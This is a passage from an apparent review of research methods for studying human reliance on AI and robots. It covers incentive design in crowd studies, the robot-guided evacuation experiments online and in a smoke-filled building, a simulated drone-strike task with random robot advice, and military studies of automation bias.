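The exact numbers depend on judgement. Two of the researchers divided the studies between them and discussed only the difficult ones. An earlier draft, which Jessica Hullman described in a blog post in January 2024, covered the same number of papers but counted 6 adequate studies out of 35. In both versions, at least about three quarters of the studies that criticised people's decisions had not clearly given those people what they needed to decide well.

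### How researchers set pay

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 papers in which crowd participants made decisions with AI. Base pay appeared in 83 of them, a bonus in 52 and both in 47. Eight didn't mention incentives. Researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amounts.

Most bonuses depended on performance, usually accuracy, but the rules differed. One study paid 5 cents for each correctly labelled review. Another paid $5 to anyone with more than 65 per cent accuracy, which gives people who are sure to pass or fail no reason to try harder. A third paid 5 cents for a right prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. Some researchers told participants about one scheme and then paid by a more generous one, as in both *Raising the Stakes* papers. This is fair to people who do badly, but experienced workers may learn that threatened losses don't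 happen.

Although 36 papers described using incentives for a purpose such as making the study more realistic, only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results. Kaur and colleagues recommend that researchers work through five steps:

1. Decide what the payment is for, including which behaviour it should encourage.
2. Set a fair base pay, using a pilot study to check how long the task takes and how hard it is.
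3. Decide whether to offer a bonus, how large it should be, and what it should reward.
4. Ask participants whether the pay seemed fair and motivated them.
5. Consider how the scheme may have affected the results, and report this.

They also provide a template for reporting pay and a public database of past schemes. They warn against very large bonuses and harsh penalties, which can put pressure on participants.

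Step 3 is hard in studies of reliance. Kaur and colleagues worked through a trip-planning study that paid £8 an hour plus 20 pence per right answer. Paying more for right answers when the AI is wrong would discourage blind acceptance, but it would also encourage the behaviour the study is trying to measure. They chose to reward overall accuracy and accept that some participants might rely on the AI. For a study of opinions about hate speech, where accuracy was not the aim, they suggested a bonus for correctly answering questions about the instructions. Nobody has yet shown that the five steps produce better data, and Kaur and colleagues left that test to later work.

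Researchers can also calculate before a study whether the pay gives participants a reason to look at the information. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, propose comparing the best possible score with the information to the best possible score without it. In their example, a participant decides whether to salt a car park before a cold night. The participant loses 10 points for salting when it doesn't freeze and 100 for failing to salt when it does. The chance of freezing is 0.6, 4.8, 10.6 or 15.9 per cent, each equally often. Someone who never sees the forecast does best by never salting, and loses 8.0 points a night on average. Someone who uses the forecast perfectly salts on the two riskier nights and loses 5.7. The forecast can therefore save a participant at most 2.3 points a night on average, however well the researchers display it.

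If that difference is a fraction of a cent, participants have little reason to study the display, and a finding that they ignored it is weak evidence about the display. *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025) applied this idea to a bidding task, in which participants who made the best use of a chart earned 35 per cent more than those who did as well as possible without it. Researchers can do the same calculation for AI advice if they know how much a careful check improves accuracy, which they can estimate in a pilot study.

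### Do real workers have stronger incentives?

Many employees also earn the same whether or not they check a particular recommendation, so the shortcuts that crowd participants take on a flat fee may be realistic. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters put in less effort when they had a better algorithm, which suggests that professionals save effort too.

But incentives can be weak in both settings and still differ. A crowd participant who finishes early can start another paid task, while a salaried employee may gain nothing by hurrying. The employee may also face an audit or a complaint, or care about the person whose case they are handling. These pressures do not necessarily improve reliance. Haduong and Smith describe a survey of business managers in which responsibility led to less appropriate use of AI advice. Comparing crowd work with a particular job therefore requires evidence on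 how long a check takes in that job and what consequences a worker faces for a mistake.

Jessica Hullman disagrees with researchers who leave a task's goal vague because real decisions are vague too. She argues that people have different goals and beliefs in an experiment than they do at work. Participants' varied guesses about what the researcher wants are unlikely to match the varied motives of people in an office. A flat fee can imitate a salaried job only if researchers know what motivates people in that job and reproduce it.

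Another option is to make participants care about the task itself. In *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions*, Haduong (2025) argues that people behave more realistically when they are absorbed in a task and want to do it well for its own sake. For research on teamwork, she built a generator of tower defence games, in which players share limited resources to hold off attackers, partly because such games are fun. For a study of AI answers to questions about recipes, she recruited people who were already familiar with recipes. Enjoyment may motivate effort that a small bonus can't, but it doesn't give mistakes real consequences.

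## A guidance robot: an online maze and a smoke-filled building

Researchers who study reliance in emergencies can't put participants in real danger, so they must simulate it. Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner, then at Georgia Tech, wanted to know whether people leaving a building would follow a robot to an exit. In their games on Mechanical Turk, many participants abandoned a robot that had guided them badly. When the group ran a similar test in a real building with artificial smoke, everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had watched it go wrong a few minutes earlier.

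### Two mazes on Mechanical Turk

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes two experiments with a maze that ran in a web browser. The experiments took place before the building study, though the paper came out after it. Participants saw the maze in first person and moved with the arrow keys. They played two rounds in different mazes, and before each round they chose whether to have a robot guide them.

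The robot behaved in one of three ways. It went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, found the exit after a detour of about 90 seconds, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. It behaved the same way in the second round, but participants did not know this when they chose. The researchers kept recruiting until 30 people had followed each kind of robot in the first round.

In the first experiment, participants could earn a $1 bonus in each round. The bonus began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. In the second experiment, an on-screen message announced an emergency, and participants would "survive" only if they got out within 60 seconds. The table combines the two kinds of failure because their results hardly differed.

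| | Cash bonus | Simulated survival |
|---|---|---|
| Used the robot in round 1 | 90 of 106 | 90 of 129 |
| Used it again after good guidance | 25 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Used it again after a failure | 42 of 60 | 31 of 60 |
| Said they trusted it in round 2, after good guidance | 24 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Said they trusted it in round 2, after a failure | 24 of 60 | 22 of 60 |

The round 2 counts come from the paper's summary of participants' comments, and some of the paper's percentages differ from these counts by one person. According to the percentages, a failure by the robot cut reported trust by 53 per cent in both experiments. Use of the robot fell by 30 per cent with the cash bonus and by 50 per cent with survival at stake. In the cash experiment, a robot that had guided people well also lost 17 per cent of its users, so the failure itself made little clear difference to use.

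Many participants in the cash experiment therefore used a robot they said they did not trust. Timing may explain part of this, since participants chose the robot after seeing it fail once but rated their trust at the end of the round, after it had failed again.

### Why people used a robot that had failed

Participants explained their choices in writing. The table counts the reasons of those who used a failed robot again.

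| Reason | Cash bonus (42 people) | Simulated survival (31 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 15 | 13 |
| Better than searching alone | 9 | 8 |
| Expected it to do better this time | 6 | 6 |
| Had not noticed that it did badly | 6 | 2 |
| It moved quickly | 0 | 2 |

Robinette and colleagues concluded that a cash bonus may be a poor way to create risk. Only about half of the participants in the cash experiment ranked money as their main motive, and the rest chose either saving time or having fun. Wagner, Robinette and Howard later reviewed the group's work in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2018) and wrote that people who distrusted the robot kept using it because they considered it better than no guide. The comments give little support for this. Of the 20 people who used a failed robot without saying they trusted it, 12 mentioned curiosity and only two thought it better than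 searching alone.

Participants seem to have taken the survival version more seriously. One wrote "Burning building, needed to get out", and almost all of those who "died" in the first round vowed to survive the second. But curiosity was still the most common reason for using a robot again after it had failed, and few people in a real fire would follow a robot out of curiosity.

The experiments also differed in more than the type of risk. In the survival version, the robot had waving arms and a sign that identified it as an emergency guide, and the instructions called the maze a building. In the cash version, a 90-second detour cost participants their bonus, but they still reached the exit. The survival round ended after 60 seconds, so anyone who stayed with the robot on that detour died. This made the failure harder to miss, which could explain some of the larger drop in use.

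The researchers had already removed failures that people were slow to notice. In pilot tests, they tried a robot that circled an obstacle, one that looped around a large area, one that searched everywhere except where the exit was, and one that kept driving into a wall. Participants did not understand that the robot had hit the wall, and some followed the searching robot for more than 15 minutes. Dropping these versions kept the experiment short, but the results therefore apply only to failures that people recognise quickly. Participants would probably have stayed longer with a robot whose failures were harder to notice.

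### An online office with a fire alarm

The group then made the game more like an evacuation. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), participants on Mechanical Turk followed a robot through a simulated office to a meeting room. The robot either went there directly or first led them through and around another room. After saying whether it had done a good job, participants read that a fire alarm had gone off.

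Participants had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a clearly visible sign pointed to another exit at about the same distance. They could also go back to the main entrance. In the emergency, 71 per cent of the 56 people whom the robot had guided efficiently followed it, compared with 24 per cent of the 58 it had taken on a detour.

For other participants, the robot apologised for the detour or promised to do better. Neither message clearly helped when the robot gave it on arrival at the meeting room, but when the robot gave either one during the emergency, participants followed it about as often as they followed the efficient robot. The statement "This exit is closer" also worked, although it wasn't really true. These results exclude people who could not say afterwards what the robot had told them. Such checks removed 29 per cent of the 450 otherwise usable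 participants, so the messages would probably have less effect on people who pay less attention.

The group had also checked whether people understand a robot's signals equally well on a screen and in person. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2016), in *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities*, compared 64 people who watched videos of a simulated robot, 64 who watched videos of a real one, and 48 who stood in front of it. Participants said what they thought the robot was asking them to do, such as turn left or stay in place. Understanding was similar in all three settings for all but one design.

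That experiment tested comprehension. The researchers expected obedience to be different because, in an earlier study, people threw books in the bin when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over video.

### The building study

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, moved the office scenario into a real building. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the volunteers were mostly students and did not know the study's true purpose. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher led each of them to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. For half of the people in the main experiment, the robot went to the wrong room and drove in circles before reaching the right one.

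While the participant was reading, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. The participant opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, which was now brightly lit, with its arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the participant had come in through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot.

The researchers had expected the robot's earlier mistakes to make people less willing to follow it, so they tried other kinds of failure on small groups. In one condition, an experimenter said the robot had broken down. In another, the robot pointed towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the paper's statement that only errors during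 the emergency persuaded anyone not to follow the robot.

Different accounts give different totals. Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, list 13 people in each half of the main experiment and, in the follow-up conditions, five with an immobilised robot and six with incorrect guidance. Since 42 people took part overall, the condition with the broken robot must have had another five. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) mentions four people besides the 26, two who never left the conference room and two whom the researchers removed from the study, so the perfect score doesn't count them.

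In *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Wagner and colleagues instead reported that all 13 people whose robot had not failed followed it, and that 27 of the 29 whose robot had failed followed it or stood by it. Their total is 40 people and Robinette's is 39, a difference too small to matter.

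The main experiment is weaker evidence of overreliance than the headlines suggested. The robot pointed to a real exit, so following it was surprising after the earlier failures but not in itself a mistake. Pointing to the dark room was clearly wrong, but only six people saw guidance of this kind.

### Possible explanations

The online office and the building study had much the same story, but they differed in many details.

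| | Online office | Building |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Mechanical Turk workers, average age 32 | Volunteers at Georgia Tech, mostly students |
| Pay | $2 | $10 |
| Emergency | Written message and a 30-second countdown | Unannounced smoke and alarm |
| Between the failure and the alarm | One question about how well the robot had guided them | A survey and a magazine article |
| Followed after good guidance | 71% of 56 | 13 of 13 |
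| Followed after a detour | 24% of 58 | 13 of 13 |

People in the building followed the robot more than people online did, even when it had made no mistakes. An explanation therefore has to account for this general rise in following as well as the lack of a visible effect from the robot's mistakes. With 13 people in each group, the building study could have missed a small effect, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as the 47-point gap online.

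One explanation is stress. Wagner and colleagues point to earlier research in which people in emergencies became passive and accepted directions, and suggest that adrenaline may narrow attention to the most obvious route. But their own participants did not seem very frightened. Some said they had seen and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. According to Wagner's slides, participants rated the scenario low for realism, although their answers showed a noticeable change in confusion. People followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic.

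People also do what robots ask when there is no emergency. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it into a locked dormitory. About 80 per cent of individuals let it in when it was disguised as a food delivery robot. Fifteen participants thought the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them still let it in.

The dormitory result fits a second explanation, that the robot had become an authority figure. Some participants in the building said they followed it because of its sign. But the robot in the online office also had a sign and pointing arms, and most people ignored it after a detour. If authority explains the difference, that authority must have come from something the browser version lacked, such as the robot's physical presence or the institution behind it.

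There is better evidence that people overlooked the marked exit. Many participants in the building said they had concentrated on the robot and had not noticed the exit sign. In a smoky hallway, a person may see little besides a brightly lit machine. Online, the sign was hard to miss on a small screen, and across all conditions, 126 of the 149 people who did not follow the robot went to the nearby marked exit. However, participants in the building had come in through the marked doorway, so they knew a way out even if they missed the sign.

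If participants never considered that route, their behaviour is little evidence that they trusted the robot. Wagner and colleagues define trust as accepting a risk in the belief that someone else will reduce it, which requires knowing that there is an alternative. They accept that participants in the building experiment may not have known of one. When asked, 81 per cent of participants said that following the robot showed they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues think that people inferred this from what they had just done.

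Participants may also have assumed that the experiment was safe, but that alone can't explain the difference, because people playing a game at home were at least as safe. Their beliefs about what the researchers wanted may matter more. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the researchers considered whether people had followed the robot out of politeness, or because they thought they had to do so to finish the study. In the online office, the instructions ruled this out by stating that participants could take any path without affecting their pay. The people in the building had agreed to follow a robot to a room, and then met the same robot pointing the way. Since they did not expect an emergency, nobody could have told them in advance that they were free to ignore the robot during one.

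The participants also differed, and the researchers suggested that young university students might be more trusting of technology. The group didn't test students in the online office or crowd workers in the building, so the results can't separate the effect of the people from that of the setting. In the study of robot signals, crowd workers and people recruited on campus mostly gave similar answers, but they were only interpreting gestures.

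The procedures also differed just before the alarm. Online participants had to judge the robot's guidance immediately before deciding whether to follow it again, which probably kept the detour in their minds. Participants in the building read an article between the robot's guidance and the alarm. Most of them remembered the robot's mistake when asked, so forgetting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

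### Ethical limits and the move to virtual reality

Institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on people, limit the risks an experiment can involve. Wagner and colleagues think this is why studies of trust so often use the loss of money as the risk. A fake fire avoids the danger of a real one, but it works only if participants don't know about it in advance, and they could hurt themselves if they panic or run.

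Holbrook, Holman and colleagues write in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* that research is held back because it is hard to stage an emergency that is convincing, safe and acceptable to a review board. Large physical experiments are still possible. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm on 112 unsuspecting participants, some alone and some in groups.

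Wagner and Holbrook's team turned to virtual reality, in which participants wear a headset and look around a simulated building. In one scenario, a robot shows the participant round a university building, makes two obvious navigation errors, and then gives bad advice when a gunman attacks. The researchers tried to keep participants from feeling obliged to follow the robot. Beforehand, it tells them that they can go anywhere and gives them two minutes to explore a different building while it follows them. It also tells them that they can leave by any exit they see. In a comparison condition, the robot switches itself off when the shooting starts, which shows what people do without its advice.

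Holbrook and colleagues are adding suits that stimulate nerves and muscles, so that a simulated injury hurts. The pain would give participants a real reason to avoid danger, so the experiment would rely less on pretence, but the review board would again have to consider physical harm.

### Does virtual reality reproduce the physical results?

*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a preregistered study that used virtual reality to replicate an earlier physical evacuation experiment. Preregistration means that researchers record their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later. In both settings, participants followed a robot to a location and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit, although closer and more familiar ones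 were available.

The two versions matched closely in which exit people chose, how long they took to leave and how much they trusted the robot. The researchers also used the virtual data to build a model of how people move, which predicted evacuees' positions in the physical building with an average error of 0.42 centimetres. This is good evidence that a simulation can reproduce a physical experiment when the procedure is the same. However, the study did not compare robots that had failed with robots that had not, so it does not show whether a robot's earlier mistakes would matter as little in a headset as they did in the building.

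An experiment without a robot suggests that virtual reality can also weaken some effects. *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* tested 150 people, half in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it. A fire alarm went off while they compared pictures. Each participant was alone, with a person who left, or with a person who ignored the alarm. In both settings, participants were most likely to leave when the other person left and least likely when the other person stayed. But 43 of the 75 people in the real room left, compared with 30 of 75 in the virtual one, and the person who stayed had less influence in virtual reality.

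The same paper describes a comparison closer to the online maze, in which Kobes and colleagues tested evacuations in a real hotel and in a model of it on a computer monitor. Some of the real alarms came at night while the guests were asleep. Most participants in both versions went to the nearest emergency exit, but exit signs had more influence in the real hotel and smoke had more influence on the screen. A desktop simulation can therefore reproduce the most common choice without reproducing how strongly different cues influence people. In the robot studies, however, the signs seemed to matter more on the screen, so researchers can't apply one simple correction to every online evacuation.

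### Which kind of fidelity matters

The online office reproduced the choice that people faced in the building, with a robot that had or had not made a mistake, an alarm, and a marked exit that people could take instead of the robot's. It had reasonable functional fidelity, but this was not enough to produce the same behaviour. Behaviour in virtual reality closely matched behaviour in the building, which suggests that the online office lacked psychological fidelity.

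Fear may not be the most important part of it. Some participants in the building did not feel endangered, and in the laboratory experiment with the fire alarm, perceived risk did not significantly improve predictions of who would leave. What people notice and what they think they are supposed to do are at least as plausible candidates. In a browser game, players see all the options on one screen and are encouraged to try them. Someone in a hallway or wearing a headset has to turn and look for another way out while a robot points in one direction.

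This remains a hypothesis, because the successful replication copied the physical experiment's procedure as well as its surroundings. Participants read an article, did not expect the alarm, and met the robot again afterwards. A browser version with the same procedure might have matched the physical experiment's results too. Researchers could test this by running that procedure in a browser with students, and by having the robot make mistakes in the virtual reality version.

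The building study is also a simulation, so online results that match it do not show how people behave in a real fire. Robinette and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether the virtual or the physical version comes closer to a real emergency. Someone who believes the smoke is real might follow the robot even more readily, or might run for the door they came in by, as evacuees tend to do.

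## A simulated drone strike in the laboratory and online

The robot evacuation experiments differed in task, participants and surroundings, so their conflicting results are hard to explain. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, kept the task almost the same in a laboratory and online. Participants in a drone simulation decided whether to fire a missile, with advice from a robot. The advice was random, but in both settings participants changed their answer in most cases where the robot disagreed.

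### One trial, step by step

Each participant completed 12 trials, which ran as follows:

1. Eight grey aerial photographs of buildings appear for 650 milliseconds each, with no gap between them. Four carry a tick, which means enemies, and four carry a tilde, which means civilians.
2. One of the middle four photographs returns without its symbol and stays on the screen.
3. The participant says whether it was marked as enemy or civilian, and rates her confidence from 0 to 100.
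4. The robot gives its opinion. It disagrees with her on half of the trials, in a fixed order that has nothing to do with who is right.
5. She answers again and rates her confidence again.
6. The robot comments on her second answer (except in one online version).
7. She fires or withdraws. If she fires, she sees an animation of the site exploding, but she never learns whether she was right.

The task is a memory test, despite its military setting. The symbol was the only sign of who was in the building, so a participant who had forgotten it could not find the answer by looking more closely.

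### Reversals and accuracy

| | Laboratory (135 students) | Online (423 people on Prolific) |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 21 | 42 |
| Women | 79% | 43% |
| Reward | Course credit | $4.50 |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
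| Went against first answer when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The fall in accuracy follows partly from the design. If a participant is right 72 per cent of the time and the robot disagrees at random, the robot is wrong in 72 per cent of the disagreements, so switching usually replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

The laboratory figures imply that when the robot disagreed, students gave up about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. This assumes that their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot later disagreed. The same calculation for the online figures gives 70 per cent of right answers and 62 per cent of wrong ones. But in the statistical models, participants in both experiments were more willing to change wrong answers than right ones. The online accuracy figures are therefore not very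 consistent with one another, and the reversal rates are a safer basis for comparing the two settings.

The laboratory experiment also tested whether a physical robot influences people more than an animated one. About half of the students sat near a life-sized humanoid with a moving face, and the rest saw an animated version projected at the same height. Students rated the physical robot slightly more intelligent (4.09 against 3.86 out of 5), but its physical presence had no detectable effect on their decisions. With fewer than 70 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

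Online, the robot's appearance and manner made a small difference. Participants changed their answer in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with the animated humanoid and 68.9 per cent with a talking machine that had cameras but no body. They did so in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with the same machine when it gave its advice in a text box and did not react to their choices.

### Random advice and missing feedback

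Random advice contains no information, so participants could not do better by following it, but they had no good way of finding this out. The robot said that it could make mistakes but not how often. Holbrook and colleagues withheld feedback to imitate decisions where nobody knows the truth at the time.

They argue that participants might have realised the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time, but this would have been difficult. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time would agree with a perfect partner on about nine trials out of 12, and with a random one on about six. A participant who thinks she is guessing would expect even a perfect partner to disagree with her half the time. Many participants felt they were close to guessing. Average confidence in the first answer was about 55 in the laboratory and 56 online, and only about 50 for answers that people later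 changed.

Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Those who believed this had good reason to follow the robot when unsure. The experiment shows that people give a lot of weight to advice of unknown quality when they can't check it. By the standard of Hullman and colleagues, it doesn't show that they reasoned badly, because they didn't have enough information to find the best decision.

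Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that people believed in the robot's competence and were not simply obeying it. However, participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have inferred that the robot was intelligent because they had followed it.

### Making the task feel serious

Before the trials, participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. The researchers asked them to take the task as seriously as possible or, according to UC Merced's *Study*, to treat the simulation as though it were real. They also explained that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not protect civilians by always withdrawing.

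Three pieces of evidence suggest that this worked. Participants said in questionnaires that they had taken the task seriously, and interviews after the laboratory sessions gave the same impression. In both experiments, people were less willing to reverse a first answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", which the researchers interpreted as reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

The self-reports are weak evidence because few people would admit to being flippant after seeing pictures of children in danger, and because the researchers excluded online participants who did not report taking the task seriously. The difference between "civilian" and "enemy" is more convincing because it comes from behaviour. It suggests the story affected people's choices, though it can't show that they felt anything like the pressure of a real strike. Holbrook and colleagues say the task was not particularly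 stressful.

### What the match between the samples supports

The two groups differed in age, sex, reward and surroundings, yet both changed their answers in most disagreements. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on using young students or having an experimenter nearby. The rate was nine points higher online, perhaps because the images were smaller on home screens and harder to remember. Because the people and the setting both changed, the comparison can't separate their effects, which could have partly cancelled out if they worked in opposite directions.

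The match between the laboratory and online results is not evidence that the task resembles real targeting. Both groups took the same memory test and received no feedback, so if these features exaggerated reliance on the AI, they would have done so in both groups. Holbrook and colleagues write that the task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures" and call for studies with military, police and emergency staff. They still see worrying implications for military use of AI, but a second sample of civilians could not provide the evidence needed to support those implications.

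### Aircraft identification in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an online experiment with a task that people could at least partly check. Survey companies recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten trials with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

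In most trials, participants then received advice that was right or wrong at random. The researchers said it came from an AI or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

Participants changed their first answer in 23 per cent of the trials with advice. Including trials where the robot agreed, the comparable rates for the drone task are about 30 per cent in the laboratory and 35 per cent online. The lower rate is surprising because participants averaged only 2.65 right answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. They may have changed their answers less often because they could see the aircraft for themselves. Some may also have confirmed their first answer because it was the easiest way through the survey, so the results may count some inattentive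 people as resisting advice.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how knowledge of AI affects reliance. In their statistical model, the chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. They interpret the peak as automation bias, another term for overreliance. But switching includes changes from wrong answers to right ones, so these figures do not show who overrelies.

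They defended using civilians by arguing that identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel and that there was no reason to expect the public to do it differently. Kahn and Horowitz later tested this assumption.

### Cadets and serving personnel

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

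| | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice, all trials | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated share of easier trials where it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were much better at the task than the matched public and less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. The true gap may be larger, because advice can mislead a participant only if her first answer was right, and cadets' first answers were probably right more often. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still undergoing testing. The description made no clear difference to the matched public.

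Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials. This measure seems flawed, because the number of trials it is based on matches the total for all easier trials with AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half of those. Taken literally, the percentages would mean that people rejected right advice about nine times in ten. In many of these cases, people must already have had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

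Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the study can't establish this. The public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets three years later. The cadets were also American and mostly male, while the public sample covered nine countries and was mostly female. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that civilians can stand in for soldiers, even when both groups do the same task.

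*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes a more realistic test that Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues ran with 81 trainee officers in Australia in 2024. The trainees watched 12 filmed scenes of about 20 seconds each while controlling a simulated gun with a mouse. A stranger carrying a rifle or a camera, for example, approached friendly troops, and the rules allowed the trainee to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some scenes had labels that imitated the output of image-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

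The labels did not significantly affect whether trainees made the correct decision. The estimates were imprecise, so a moderate effect remains possible. The researchers had warned trainees that the labels could be wrong, but the most obvious difference from the drone task is that trainees could see the person and the object throughout. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues limit their conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see.

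The largest of these military studies is *Black Box Warfare*, in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers found strong evidence of aversion to algorithms, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

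This result is evidence against the idea that soldiers defer to a recommendation because it comes from a machine. It does not rule out overreliance, because people could trust the human source more and still approve too many of the strikes that either source recommends. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

Other military research measures trust in AI or performance with it, rather than reliance. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of officers at two US war colleges about their trust in AI for strategic decisions. The US Air Force had operators work with AI in a fast-paced exercise. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley) reports the gains named in its title, but these don't show how operators respond when a recommendation is wrong.

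### What a real targeting decision adds

The drone task left out most of what surrounds a real decision to strike. The directions in the table are informed guesses, since no study has added the missing features to the task one at a time.

| Feature | Likely effect on reliance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Less reliance on wrong advice | Skilled people can spot more errors, though drills can also make the system's answer the default |
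| Rules of engagement | Less | An operator may have to identify hostile intent independently before firing |
| Teams | Either | A colleague may object, or each person may assume that someone else has checked |
| Other intelligence | Usually less | Conflicting reports give a reason to reject the advice, though matching ones make it more persuasive |
| Accountability | Either | Fear of blame encourages checking, but following an approved system may be easier to defend |
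| Experience of the system's accuracy | More if it is usually right, less after visible errors | Operators learn what to expect |

Real incidents show that these influences can work in both directions. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air defence missiles killed three people. An automated aid made an error, and established practice was to leave the system on its automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe this as a failure to rely on automation, because the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The crews in these incidents had training, colleagues and rules, so these features don't guarantee appropriate reliance. The report therefore recommends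 changes to system design and organisational processes as well as training.

The effect of accountability is especially hard to predict. Dobos and colleagues describe a concern that people may follow a machine partly to share the blame if something goes wrong. Anonymous participants in an online simulation face no blame, so they lack this motive for following the system, but they also lack the fear of punishment that might make them check it.

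Experience could matter more than any other item in the table. A random adviser would probably lose its influence if participants saw the outcome of each strike. A good system could gain influence for the same reason, and its rare errors would then be more dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Twelve trials with a random robot can't reproduce the habits that an operator forms over months of using a system that is nearly always right.

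## Supervising automation that rarely fails: air traffic and process control

A loan officer has to respond to each recommendation, but an air traffic controller whose software keeps aircraft apart may have little to do until the software misses two that are on course to collide. The controller then has to notice, without any prompt, that the software has failed to act. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, 2025) quotes the psychologist Peter Hancock's warning that people who rarely have to respond "will rarely respond when required".

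Most measures from advice experiments don't fit supervision, because supervisors don't give an answer before seeing advice and often get no recommendation at all. Researchers record the share of failures supervisors catch and how long they take to step in. An omission error is missing an event because the automation did not report it, and a commission error is following a wrong instruction from the automation. As in advice experiments, researchers need a comparison group without automation to tell whether people would have made the same mistakes on their own.

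### Judging one pair of aircraft at a time

Much of this research uses microworlds, simplified simulations of a job that novices can learn quickly. *ATC-lab* (Loft, Hill and colleagues, 2004) describes an air traffic simulator with two versions. The simpler version shows a single pair of aircraft. In the fuller version, participants search a full screen of traffic for aircraft that will pass too close together and resolve these conflicts.

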